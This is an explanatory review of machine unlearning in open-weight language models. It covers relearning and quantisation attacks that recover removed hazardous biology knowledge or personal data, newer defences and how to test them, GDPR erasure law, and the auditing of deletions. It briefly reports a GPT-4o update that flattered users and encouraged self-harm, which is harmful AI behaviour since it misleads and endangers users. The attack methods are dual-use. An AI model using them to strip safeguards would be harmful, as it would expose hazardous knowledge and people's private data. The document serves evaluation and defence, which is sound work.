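When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer, and the developer can't take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models from 2025. After outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and is downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If it turned out to contain something OpenAI had meant to remove, OpenAI could publish a better model, but every existing copy would still work.

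As with a stolen copy, the developer can't rely on filters or watch what people ask. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so a developer should expect someone to try. That person can keep trying for years, with methods that nobody knew at release.

Prompt-based tests cover only a small part of what someone who downloads the model can do. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the PB&J model resisted the prompt attacks but not the attacks on its activations or weights. A developer who had tested only with prompts would have released it believing the knowledge was inaccessible.

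### Relearning from public text

Relearning needs little skill, because anyone who downloads the model can do it with ordinary training software. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well relearning works for an attacker who has the unlearned model but neither the original model nor the full forget set. The attacker trains the model on text related to the information she wants, and the researchers made sure this text did not contain the answers.

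In one experiment, Phi-1.5 was trained to forget ten of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then trained again on forget-set questions that never mentioned one book by each author. After unlearning, one model gave the title "Le Petit Sultan" as "Tensor Law". It gave the right title again after relearning from questions about the same author's other book. The attack recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

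Two further experiments used only public information. In the first, Llama-2-7B memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it. The attacker then trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that GPT-4 had written without the novel's text. Hu and colleagues gave the model the first 40 words of each of 15 passages and measured how much of the next 40 it reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, Zephyr-7B unlearned WMDP's hazardous material. The attacker then trained it on general paragraphs about the subjects of 15 WMDP questions, based on public articles. A language model graded Zephyr's written answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives results for three of the five unlearning methods.

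| Method | Novel: after unlearning | Novel: after relearning | Hazardous answers: after unlearning | Hazardous answers: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 6.20 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained text | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 6.13 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 4.97 |
| Original model | 0.84 | – | 5.92 | – |

The Harry Potter result is the stronger of the two. General facts about Ron Weasley can't teach a model the exact wording of a passage, so the wording must still have been in the weights. The hazardous answers are harder to interpret. Two of the relearned models in the table scored higher than the original, so something other than recovery must have helped them. The original model's answer to a question about influenza began with a statement that it couldn't engineer viruses, and the relearned model's answer did not, so the extra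 training may have made the model less likely to refuse. It may also have taught the model some biology. Hu and colleagues did not run the attack on a model that had never learned the material, which would have shown how much the training taught.

One experiment was designed to explain why related text is enough. Llama-2-7B was trained to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then to forget the male names, until it never produced the pair. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name but had not broken the link between them. When the attacker trained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it began to write "Mark" after that name again. If the pair had appeared seven times in each list, it came back in every test after 17 training steps. With three appearances it came back 23% of the time, and with one it never did.

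A name or phone number that appeared once in the training data may therefore be harder to recover from related text than a fact that thousands of pages repeat. Deeb and Roger did not recover most of the random birthdays in their experiment, which fits this explanation. But this was a toy experiment, and a developer shouldn't rely on it to protect a real person.

The attacker's choice of text also matters. Lists of female names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. Unrelated text can be enough against other methods. Shankar and colleagues report that training an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of its hazardous abilities. More training doesn't always help the attacker. On TOFU, Hu and colleagues' attack became less successful after about 40 steps, so a tester who checked the model only at the end of a long run could miss the leak.

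### What the new defences assume about the attacker

Several methods published in 2026 aim to make relearning take more time or compute. Xiao and colleagues' Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) changes the model in directions that further training barely affects. In their test, the attacker trains on 80% of the forgotten facts, as in Deeb and Roger's. After the attack, a model treated with their best combination answered 26.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for a model treated with RMU. On questions about the dates of historical events, the figures were 30.9% and 64.3%.

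Xiao and colleagues are less demanding about how long the attacker trains. Their theory treats the model's response to training as linear, an approximation that works best while the weights move only a little, so the prediction that minor directions survive is most reliable for short attacks. They also leave attacks that reduce the precision of the weights to future work.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a downloader from teaching the model a forbidden subject, whether or not it ever knew the subject. Their method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), acts on the gates inside each layer, which control how much of a signal passes through. In Llama and Qwen models, a gate applies the function

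φ(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u))

to an input u. Training changes the gate's weights in proportion to the slope of this curve at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 and about −0.002 at u = −8, so at −8 each training step moves the weights about 200 times less. If a developer can push the right gates far enough below zero, an attacker's training will hardly affect them.

The developer finds those gates by briefly training a throwaway copy of the model on the forbidden subject and noting which gates become more active. She then returns to the original weights and trains the model to keep those gates below a fixed negative threshold, suppress forbidden answers, and preserve ordinary ones.

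In practice, GSU reduced the average slope at the chosen gates of Qwen3.5-2B by only about a quarter. To test the protection, Li, Wang and colleagues trained models on questions about invented authors the models had never seen. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a few words of an answer to produce the rest. After five passes over 200 questions, the undefended Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.92. With GSU, it scored 92.85 if the developer had prepared with other questions about the same authors, so GSU gave no protection. It scored 45.08 if the developer had used the attacker's exact questions, which no developer can expect to know in advance.

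GSU did better on WMDP, where the model already had the knowledge. After 125 steps of relearning, it scored 34.13% on biology, compared with 65.36% for the undefended model. But RMU scored 34.83% in the same test, and other researchers have repeatedly undone RMU with short fine-tuning. That suggests the attack, which ran for 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.000004, was too weak to separate a good defence from a poor one. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* gives the usual range in this research as 0.00001 to 0.00005, and describes its own choice of 0.00001 as conservative.

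*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) proves an upper bound on how far an attacker can raise the model's chance of giving a forgotten answer. The bound rises the longer she trains the model. In the paper's experiments, word overlap with the forgotten answers stayed at or below 0.33 as the attacker's budget grew a hundredfold, while attacks on other methods approached full recovery. *RepSelect* also tested an attacker who knew how the defence worked. She recovered less than someone who only fine-tuned the model, and the paper concludes that knowing the defence brings no advantage. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the test used only one adaptive attack, designed by the people who built the defence.

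### Recovery through lower precision

A downloader may unintentionally restore forgotten knowledge by quantising the model, as many people do to fit open-weight models on cheaper hardware. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantisation one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no careful prompts or further training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, explain why it works. A simple form of quantisation rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step size Δ:

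Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits. In their example the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the edit disappears, while at 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8 and the edit survives. Some weights near a rounding boundary will still change at 4 bits, but if the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 3 moves only 3/25, or 12%, of them to a new value. The 4-bit unlearned model therefore ends up close to a 4-bit copy of the original.

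Methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities change the weights as little as possible, so rounding the weights can easily undo their edits. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models treated with these methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% at 4 bits. The table gives scores for copying passages from the Harry Potter books, where lower is better.

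| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retained text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, held close to the original on retained text | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

The retrained model's score hardly changed at 4 bits, so rounding brings back knowledge already in the weights. The percentages appear to compare each model with the original at the same precision. For example, 75.6 is 89% of the original's 85.3 after rounding, but only 76% of what the original could copy before rounding. More careful quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ, brought back about as much of MUSE's news articles as simple rounding did.

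Zhang and colleagues tried larger edits, limited to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. With the first unlearning method in the table, this cut copying at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also cut the model's score on what it should have kept from 51.3 to 35.5.

Later work has confirmed the problem and reduced it. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods on TOFU and found no recovery at 8 bits, but clear recovery at 4 bits for the methods that had really made the model forget. The method that forgot most also had the worst ratio, with a score 18.9 times higher at 4 bits, but this was a rise from only 0.008 to about 0.15.

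*KUDA* (2026), a method that pushes hidden states away from their original values, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports small rises for its own method, MASC, with copying of news articles up 4.69 points to 5.79 and factual recall up 9.43 points to 28.80. Zhang and colleagues' retrained model scored 36.0 for recall at 4 bits on the same benchmark, so MASC's remaining recall may be no more than a model could infer.

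One remedy for forgetting lost through quantisation may conflict with protection against relearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the edit in a small add-on (LoRA) and merges it into the weights before quantisation. This preserved forgetting at 4 bits better than editing all the weights. But Hu and colleagues warn that models unlearned this way are particularly easy to relearn. Their figures support this only weakly, since after gradient ascent the relearned model scored 5.2 with an add-on and 6.2 without one. Until someone tests both quantisation and relearning on the same models, developers should test a defence against each. Quantising takes little time, so they have no good reason to publish weights without first trying the common 4-bit formats.

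### First release or replacement

If a developer removes material before publishing a model for the first time, and the original stays private, outsiders have only the unlearned version. They can retrain it to recover the material, quantise it and read its activations, but they can't compare it with the original. The original has not stayed private if the developer started from a public base model that already had the knowledge, published earlier checkpoints, or served the original through an interface whose users saved its replies.

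Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, for example by letting people fine-tune it through an interface before anyone can download it. The developer would usually let them train it on any data, because she wants to see what they would do with the weights. If they recover the removed material, she can still repair the model or decide not to release the weights.

If a cleaned model replaces one that is already public, the original stays in circulation and attackers have two-version access by default. Someone who wants the hazardous knowledge can run the old file instead of attacking the replacement. Other people may also have quantised or fine-tuned the old version and published the results under new names. The replacement protects only against people who come later and find the new file first. A relearning test of the replacement doesn't measure the risk from people who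 have the old version, even if the replacement gets a perfect score.

Replacing published weights can make the personal data that was removed easier to recover. Suppose a hospital group publishes a model trained on doctors' letters, and a patient asks it to remove hers. The group retrains without her letters and publishes the new weights. Anyone who has both files can run Wu and colleagues' reconstruction attack with no query limits and no need for saved replies. That attack gained most when the developer had retrained exactly, so exact retraining, the best method for a first release, can reveal the most when used for a replacement.

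A developer can make the comparison harder by leaving the record out of the next version, which will differ from the old one in many other ways. Until then, new users would keep downloading the old version, with the record in it, unless she withdraws that version. That may be acceptable for one patient's letters, particularly if the old model rarely reproduces them. If she publishes a model that differs only in the deletion, she should first attack it using both the old and new weights, and should avoid announcing what she removed.

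### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can filter hazardous text out of the training data before training a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. They listed technical terms from the WMDP biology papers and flagged any document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training data. A looser filter used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

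O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models with much more training than the unlearning studies used, about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology text left out of the original training data. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to divert its hidden states when it reads harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

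O'Brien and colleagues also noticed that choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question gives 46% accuracy. They therefore removed 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate test in which the model never saw the options side by side. An attack on the models' activations raised multiple-choice scores but not scores on the second test, so it may have improved the models' guessing. This is a good reason to doubt relearning results based only on multiple-choice accuracy.

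Filtering has limits even when it works:

- The model can still use text that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract next to each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.
- The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At $3 an hour for each, that is about $100, so the obstacle is finding the right text and knowing what to do with it more than paying for the computing.
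- The evidence comes from fairly small models that the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP. A larger model might infer more from the documents that remain. Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and that it seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics.
- A filter that misses something can't be corrected without training the model again.

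Filtering is a form of exact removal that requires the developer to identify the forget set before training. It suits a field such as virology, but not personal data that someone asks to have deleted after training.

### What a fair test has to fix

Casper and colleagues describe tests of open-weight models as patchy. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. When outsiders attack a defence, they say, even the best usually gives way within several hundred training steps, although designers often report resistance to thousands of examples. The designers' own attacks differ so much that their results can't be compared:

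| Source | What the attacker trains on | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, on TOFU | Part of the forget set, without the answers | Up to 64 steps |
| *BLADE* | The whole forget set | One pass |
| *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* | 50 documents from the forget set | Five passes, at most 500 steps |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, on WMDP | Other documents on the same subject | 150 steps |
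| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology papers, 305 million tokens in all | About 10,000 steps |

Testers should report at least the training text and how it relates to the test questions, the number of steps, the learning rate and the compute used. They should also report how many settings they tried, because an attack that fails at one learning rate may succeed at another. Fixing all of this in advance allows a fair ranking of unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* uses one fixed attack for this purpose and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

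The attacked model must also remain useful. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) does not count a model as robust if its general abilities have collapsed. Similarly, Li, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the resulting model still works on ordinary tasks.

Above all, the tester needs to run the same attack on a reference model that never learned the material. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) does this by running a relearning attack, using a tenth of the forget set, on both the unlearned model and a model trained only on retained data. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 50% on a hazardous subject after 20 steps of relearning, and a filtered reference model needs 5,000. The unlearned model clearly kept most of what it knew. If the tester had stopped after 10 steps, both models might have looked safe. If she had tested them only after 100,000 steps, both might have scored 60%,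 and the unlearned model would have looked as good as the filtered one.

Testing at a single attack budget can't show whether the knowledge is gone, because an attacker with enough text and training can teach a model the subject from nothing. Casper and colleagues accept that safeguards in the weights can only make harmful fine-tuning more laborious. They add that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how hard it is for attackers to get suitable text. A tester should therefore run the attack at many budgets, from a few steps up to the point where the reference model also learns the material, and report the whole curve. A developer who publishes the weights has to choose which budget on that curve to plan for, knowing that computing will get cheaper for attackers every year.

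## Legal requests to delete data

People who ask a company to delete their data usually rely on a law, and its wording helps determine how much access a test should assume an attacker has. In the European Union, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 gives people a right to make the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data, erase it "without undue delay". The United Kingdom has kept this article in its own version of the GDPR.

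### What a controller has to erase

The right to deletion applies only on certain grounds. According to *Right of deletion*, a page from Spain's tax authority, the Agencia Tributaria, it applies, for example, when the controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose, when the person has withdrawn her consent and the controller has no other legal basis, or when she objects to the processing.

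Objections matter most for language models. A developer that collects text from the web can't ask everyone mentioned in it for consent, so it may claim a "legitimate interest" in training on it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), people have a right to object whenever a controller relies on that basis.

The right also has exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or for public health. A news archive may therefore be able to keep an accurate article that its subject wants deleted.

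Where the right applies, it covers more than the data a product shows its users. *The right to be forgotten in the GDPR*, from the campaign group KEI, reproduces Recital 65 of the Regulation, which connects the right to cases where the "retention" of data breaks the law. A company retains a file even if no customer can reach it, so a developer would have to look for the person's data in training files, backups, saved conversations and the document stores that its agents search. Finding and deleting plain text in these places is ordinary work, but it is harder to decide whether the model's weights count as another copy.

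According to the Data Protection Commission, a controller must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that a person wants them to erase links to her data and copies of it. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. If a published model's weights contain her data, the developer could write to the companies that host copies, but it can't reach everyone who has downloaded them.

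### When a model holds personal data

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, whether a trained model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered in December that this is not always so, and gave national authorities a framework for deciding each case.

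The EDPB reasons that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce it. Information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, as long as software can extract it, so a developer can't argue that the weights are only numbers.

Some models hold personal data by design. The Board's examples are a model that a developer has fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate the voice, and a model designed to answer questions about a named person with personal data from its training. For any other model trained on personal data, a developer who calls it anonymous has to satisfy two conditions:

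- The likelihood that someone can extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Authorities have to judge both against "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person, a phrase from the GDPR. The Board cites two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice for the "insignificant" threshold, *Breyer* (2016) and *OC v Commission* (2024).

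The first condition corresponds to weight access, and the second to text-only and token-probability access. The Board uses "extraction" to mean, in particular, deducing data from the model itself with little or no use of an interface. It adds that authorities should consider direct access to the model even when the developer has reduced the risk in deployment. It also accepts that some measures lower the chance of a leak through queries without changing the risk of direct extraction. A filter on a chatbot's replies, for example, can help meet the second condition but not the first.

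To judge how hard an attacker would try, authorities should look at the training data and the model, the context of its release, any extra information the attacker would need, the cost and time of getting it, and the technology available. Casper and colleagues noted that retraining an unlearned model may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is hard to see how a developer could call such retraining unlikely once anyone can download the weights.

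The Board accepts different levels of testing depending on who can access the model. It contrasts a publicly available model, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods, with one that only employees can use. But it wants authorities to consider that a model might be disclosed unintentionally or that third parties might get access by accident. A company with a closed model can therefore argue for a lighter test of its weights, but it has weak grounds for skipping the test.

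The Board's wording also covers the means available to the controller. A provider that keeps the original model, the unlearned model and the training files has two-version access and more information than any outside attacker. On a literal reading, it could not call its model anonymous while it could still use those files to pick out the person's data. The Board does not state this consequence, and an authority might not go so far, but it is a good reason to treat the files and the old versions as part of the same request.

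The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", which rules out relying on averages. Suppose a model trained on data about a million people reveals nothing about 999,999 of them but always gives the last one's phone number. The average leak rate is one in a million, but the model still fails. Most unlearning benchmarks report averages over a forget set, so a good score on such a benchmark would not be enough to show that a model meets this standard.

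A company also has to be able to prove its claim. The Board notes that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Its examples of what to test include membership inference, verbatim repetition of training data and reconstruction. Ideally, the company's documents would describe its threat model and record who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the company's measures worked, it can find a breach of the duty of accountability without extracting any data itself. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists the possible sanctions as fines, temporary limits and the erasure of unlawfully processed data.

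The test applies to the whole model, not to a single deletion. A developer might remove everything about Alice, but the model would still not be anonymous if it output Bob's address. The Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a model that passes, so Alice would have nothing to erase from its weights. She would still have a claim to erasure from the training files.

### How a deletion request differs from a safety claim

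A person who asks a developer to delete her data already knows what should have been removed, so she can ask the model the exact question and recognise the answer at once. This is why Patil and colleagues count the data owner among their attackers. By contrast, someone who wants weapons instructions from a model doesn't know them beforehand, so removing them works if he can't get anything useful.

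A person who asks a company to delete her data normally has the weakest access to the model. She can only type into the product like any other customer. A reply without her data is weak evidence that the company deleted it, because the model may never have memorised it or a filter may be hiding it. Token probabilities would help her only if she could compare them with those of a model retrained without her data, which she doesn't have.

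The harm may instead come from revealing that her record was in the training data at all, as in Lee and colleagues' medical example. Excessive unlearning can also reveal this, so the right target for her request is the behaviour of a model retrained without her record.

An auditor can ask for access that an attacker would have to steal or do without:

| Who tests | Knows the deleted data | Access to the model |
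|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Rarely | The interface, or the weights if the developer has published them |
| The person who asked | Yes | The same as a stranger |
| An auditor for a regulator | Yes, from the request | Whatever the provider has to hand over, possibly both versions |
| The provider | Yes, until it erases its own copies | Everything |

The person who asked for the deletion can't check the findings of the testers with better access, so she has to trust either the provider's own evidence or a regulator who looks into it.

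### Evidence that only the provider can produce

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) try to give people some evidence of deletion. They argue that researchers test how well a model forgets, what it keeps and whether outsiders can detect the removal, but not whether the provider can show that the removal happened. They call this last property auditability.

Their evidence is a comparison between the two models. For each token in a record, the provider takes the logarithm of the probability under the original model and subtracts the logarithm under the unlearned one. The audit score is the average over the record's tokens:

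G = (1/T) · Σₜ [log p_original(yₜ) − log p_unlearned(yₜ)]

T is the number of tokens, and yₜ is the token at position t, given the earlier tokens. In the invented example below, each record has three tokens.

| Record | Original model | Unlearned model | Difference for each token | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.30, 0.69, 0.41 | 1.13 |
| Retained | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.8, 0.92 | 0.11, 0.00, −0.02 | 0.03 |

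The provider chooses a threshold score to separate deleted records from retained ones, and counts a record as deleted if it scores above the threshold. Tiwary and colleagues measure auditability by AUC, which here is the chance that a random deleted record scores higher than a random retained one. An outsider can't compute the score because she sees only one model.

Some of the eleven unlearning methods tested on TOFU left a clear gap between the scores of deleted and retained records, and others did not. After gradient ascent on the largest forget set, for example, the AUC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was only 0.623. Tiwary and colleagues therefore train such models further with GapWiden, which penalises the model whenever a deleted record's score is below 6 and keeps the scores of retained records near zero. A score of 6 means that the probability of each token has fallen by a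 factor of about 400 on average.

A wide gap means the model assigns certain text a very low probability, so it may answer oddly when someone asks about that text. A second step, GapVeil, hides this from customers. When a question arrives, the original model drafts an answer, and the system computes the draft's score from both models. If the score is below the threshold, the customer gets the draft. If not, the system bans the draft's content words and asks the original model again, up to three more times.

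Suppose a customer asks what a patient's treatment was for, after the clinic has deleted her record. The original model drafts "psoriasis". The unlearned model gives that word a very low probability, so the score is high and the system rejects the draft. The system then bans "psoriasis", and the original model drafts "eczema", which is plausible under both models, so the customer sees that answer. If all four drafts fail, the published procedure returns the one with the lowest score, even though that score is still above the threshold.

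The table gives average scores over the eleven methods, where 1 is the best possible. The "retained" column measures how much of the right answer the system gives on questions it should still be able to answer.

| Benchmark | Version | Forgotten | Retained | Hidden from outsiders | Auditable by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 400 questions | Unlearning alone | 0.904 | 0.631 | 0.753 | 0.944 |
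| TOFU, 400 questions | With the added steps | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| MUSE, news | Unlearning alone | 0.575 | 0.569 | 0.769 | 0.846 |
| MUSE, news | With the added steps | 0.887 | 0.380 | 0.833 | 0.993 |

On TOFU, every average rose. On news articles, the system lost a third of its score on retained questions. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this loss to the deleted and retained articles mentioning many of the same people and events, which leads the system to also reject correct answers that it should allow.

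The scores for hiding the deletion look better than they should. Tiwary and colleagues' attacker looks in the model's replies for refusals and repetitive text that would distinguish deleted authors from invented ones the model never saw. The score counts any AUC below one half as perfect, although, as they point out, an attacker can reverse her rule. When they allowed for this on a smaller Llama model, her effective AUC was between 0.61 and 0.65 for every method. The figure for gradient ascent was 0.60 before any of the added steps, so the system did not improve on it.

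#### The model that answers has not forgotten

Under GapVeil, the original model writes every answer and the unlearned model only checks drafts. The provider can therefore show an auditor an excellent score for the unlearned model, even though the model that answers customers still contains the deleted record.

This system would probably pass an interface test. The result under the EDPB's two conditions depends on which kind of access the authority considers. Queries may rarely bring out the record, but anyone with direct access to the servers could run the original model without the check and ask for it. The provider also has to keep the original model for as long as the service runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that concerns retention. The system may work well for keeping a record out of replies, but it is poor evidence that a company has erased anything.

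Tiwary and colleagues assume that the weights stay confidential. They warn that someone who got hold of either model's weights could in theory use the engineered gap to extract the data that people had asked to delete, and they consider the method a severe privacy risk for open-weight models.

The audit score has limits even without GapVeil. GapWiden trains the model on the same quantity that the audit measures, so a high score shows that the training worked on that wording of the record. The model that forgot a fact in Romanized Hindi but kept it in the native script might have passed such an audit. The provider also needs the text of the deleted record to compute the score. It can do this before erasing its last copy, but a later audit would require the person to send in the data she wanted deleted.

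A more cautious provider could compute the score in front of an auditor, serve the unlearned model and destroy the original. The odd replies would then be visible. Without the added steps, the attacker's AUC reached the equivalent of 0.87 for one of the methods, so an attacker could tell from some of these models whose data the company had deleted.

### Deletions that leave no visible trace

Exact retraining avoids these difficulties with the model itself, but the person may not be able to tell that it happened. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models on two datasets and removed single examples by retraining, so they knew each deletion was real. They then ran membership inference on the models, with a limit on false alarms. The attack did better than guessing on average but missed many of the deletions.

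The evaluator then got access to more of each model's activations. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when it looked beyond the 36 dimensions that the classifier's last layer uses. The models had not changed, so it had missed these deletions at first because of its limited access. It did not detect other deletions at any number of dimensions tested.

#### How many measurements an auditor needs

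Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on auditors who want to cover everyone. Suppose an auditor takes a fixed set of measurements on the model before and after a deletion. For each of n people, she wants a score, computed as a weighted sum of the measurements, that is high if the company has deleted that person's data and low if it has deleted someone else's. Let ρ be the largest response to someone else's deletion, as a share of the response to the right one. The number d of independent measurements must then satisfy

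d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ²)

For 1,000 people and a tolerance of 10%, she needs at least 91 measurements. If she tolerates no response, she needs 1,000. For any fixed tolerance below one half, a second bound shows that the number of measurements has to grow with the logarithm of the number of people.

The result rules out a short standard checklist that would reliably tell a million people apart. An auditor may still be able to check one request carefully by choosing measurements that suit that person.

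#### What an evaluator counts

The choice of measurements can matter as much as their number. Luo and colleagues trained simple models on pairs of 16 colours and 16 shapes, with each of the 256 pairs appearing once, and removed one pair at a time by retraining. An evaluator that counted colours and shapes separately in 1,020 outputs could not reliably identify any of the deletions, but one that counted pairs in the same outputs identified all 256.

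Removing the red circle lowers the counts for red and for circles. Removing the red square also lowers the count for red, so separate counts partly confuse the two removals. Similarly, an auditor who separately counted how often a patient's name and psoriasis appeared in the output of a clinic's model could miss how often they appeared together, which is the count that matters.

Auditors should keep individual outputs, because averaging too early can hide what a test needs to detect. Luo and colleagues' evaluator covered every pair when they combined colour and shape in each output before averaging, but none when they averaged first. Larger samples did not always help. One decision rule worked for all 256 pairs with 1,020 outputs but for none with 8,192, because it raised too many false alarms with the larger sample.

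#### Half a deletion

People often ask a provider to delete several items, and the provider may delete only some of them. An auditor can miss this if she has calibrated her score only on deletions of other people's data.

Suppose Alice wants two letters removed. The auditor checks that the score is high when the company has deleted both letters, and low when it has deleted two letters by other people. A score that depends only on the first letter would pass both checks, but it would also be high if the company had deleted only that letter.

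Luo and colleagues searched for the best possible score for each of 120 pairs of records, with responses to other deletions limited to 25% of the full response. All 120 pairs met this limit when the comparisons included only deletions that left both records in place. When 28 of the 91 comparisons were deletions that removed only one of the two records, no pair met it, and the lowest achievable response to a wrong deletion rose from 14% to 43%.

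Sometimes no weighted sum of the measurements can give a full deletion a high score and partial deletions low ones. For example, if the measurements after a full deletion lie exactly halfway between those after two partial deletions, the full deletion's score is always the average of the two partial scores. The auditor then needs a different kind of measurement.

#### What the approximate methods did

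Retraining met the standard for all pairs in the colour–shape task. Approximate methods did much worse as the number of pairs grew. The table gives the share of pairs for which the evaluator recognised the requested deletion at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every other request.

| Number of pairs | Retraining | Best approximate method |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 97.9% |
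| 64 | 100% | 29.2% |
| 256 | 100% | 16.5% |

Most failures came from damage to data that should have stayed. Pairs that shared the deleted pair's colour or shape were 11.8% of the alternatives, but they caused 76.7% of the false alarms for NPO after 60 training steps. With 800 steps, five of the 28 configurations covered all 256 pairs, so the methods can work, but a developer would have to find the right settings. Both the task and the models are very simple compared with a chatbot and its training data.

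If retraining changes nothing that outsiders can see, they can't learn that a person asked for her data to be deleted, which protects her. But she also can't tell whether the company retrained its model or ignored her. Data with no visible effect may still have mattered, since some of the deletions that Luo and colleagues first missed showed up when they looked further into the model.

### Proof of process

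If a deletion can't be verified from the model itself, the provider can try to show what it did. In one proposal, called proof of learning, the provider saves intermediate versions of the weights during training and records the data used at each step. A verifier then repeats some of the steps to check whether they produce the same weights. Other proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which let the provider prove cryptographically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs.

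Tiwary and colleagues note in their review of this work that a provider can forge training records by reordering the data. A simplified example shows why the weights alone can't show whether a particular record was used. Suppose a training step moves a weight by the average of two records' contributions. A batch with contributions of 2 and 6 moves it by 4, as does a batch with 3 and 5. If Alice's record contributed the 6, the provider can log the second batch instead, and a verifier who repeats the step will get the same weight.

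A log is therefore more convincing if the provider has to register its list of training data before training starts, so that it can't search afterwards for a batch that fits. Even then, a verifier learns only that one training run left out Alice's record, not whether the provider has kept the old model.

Tiwary and colleagues consider membership inference from outside a weak substitute because it lacks a valid baseline for language models. They also mention WaterDrum, in which data owners watermark their text and later check whether the model's output still shows the watermark. This might suit a publisher, but few individuals will have watermarked their old forum posts.

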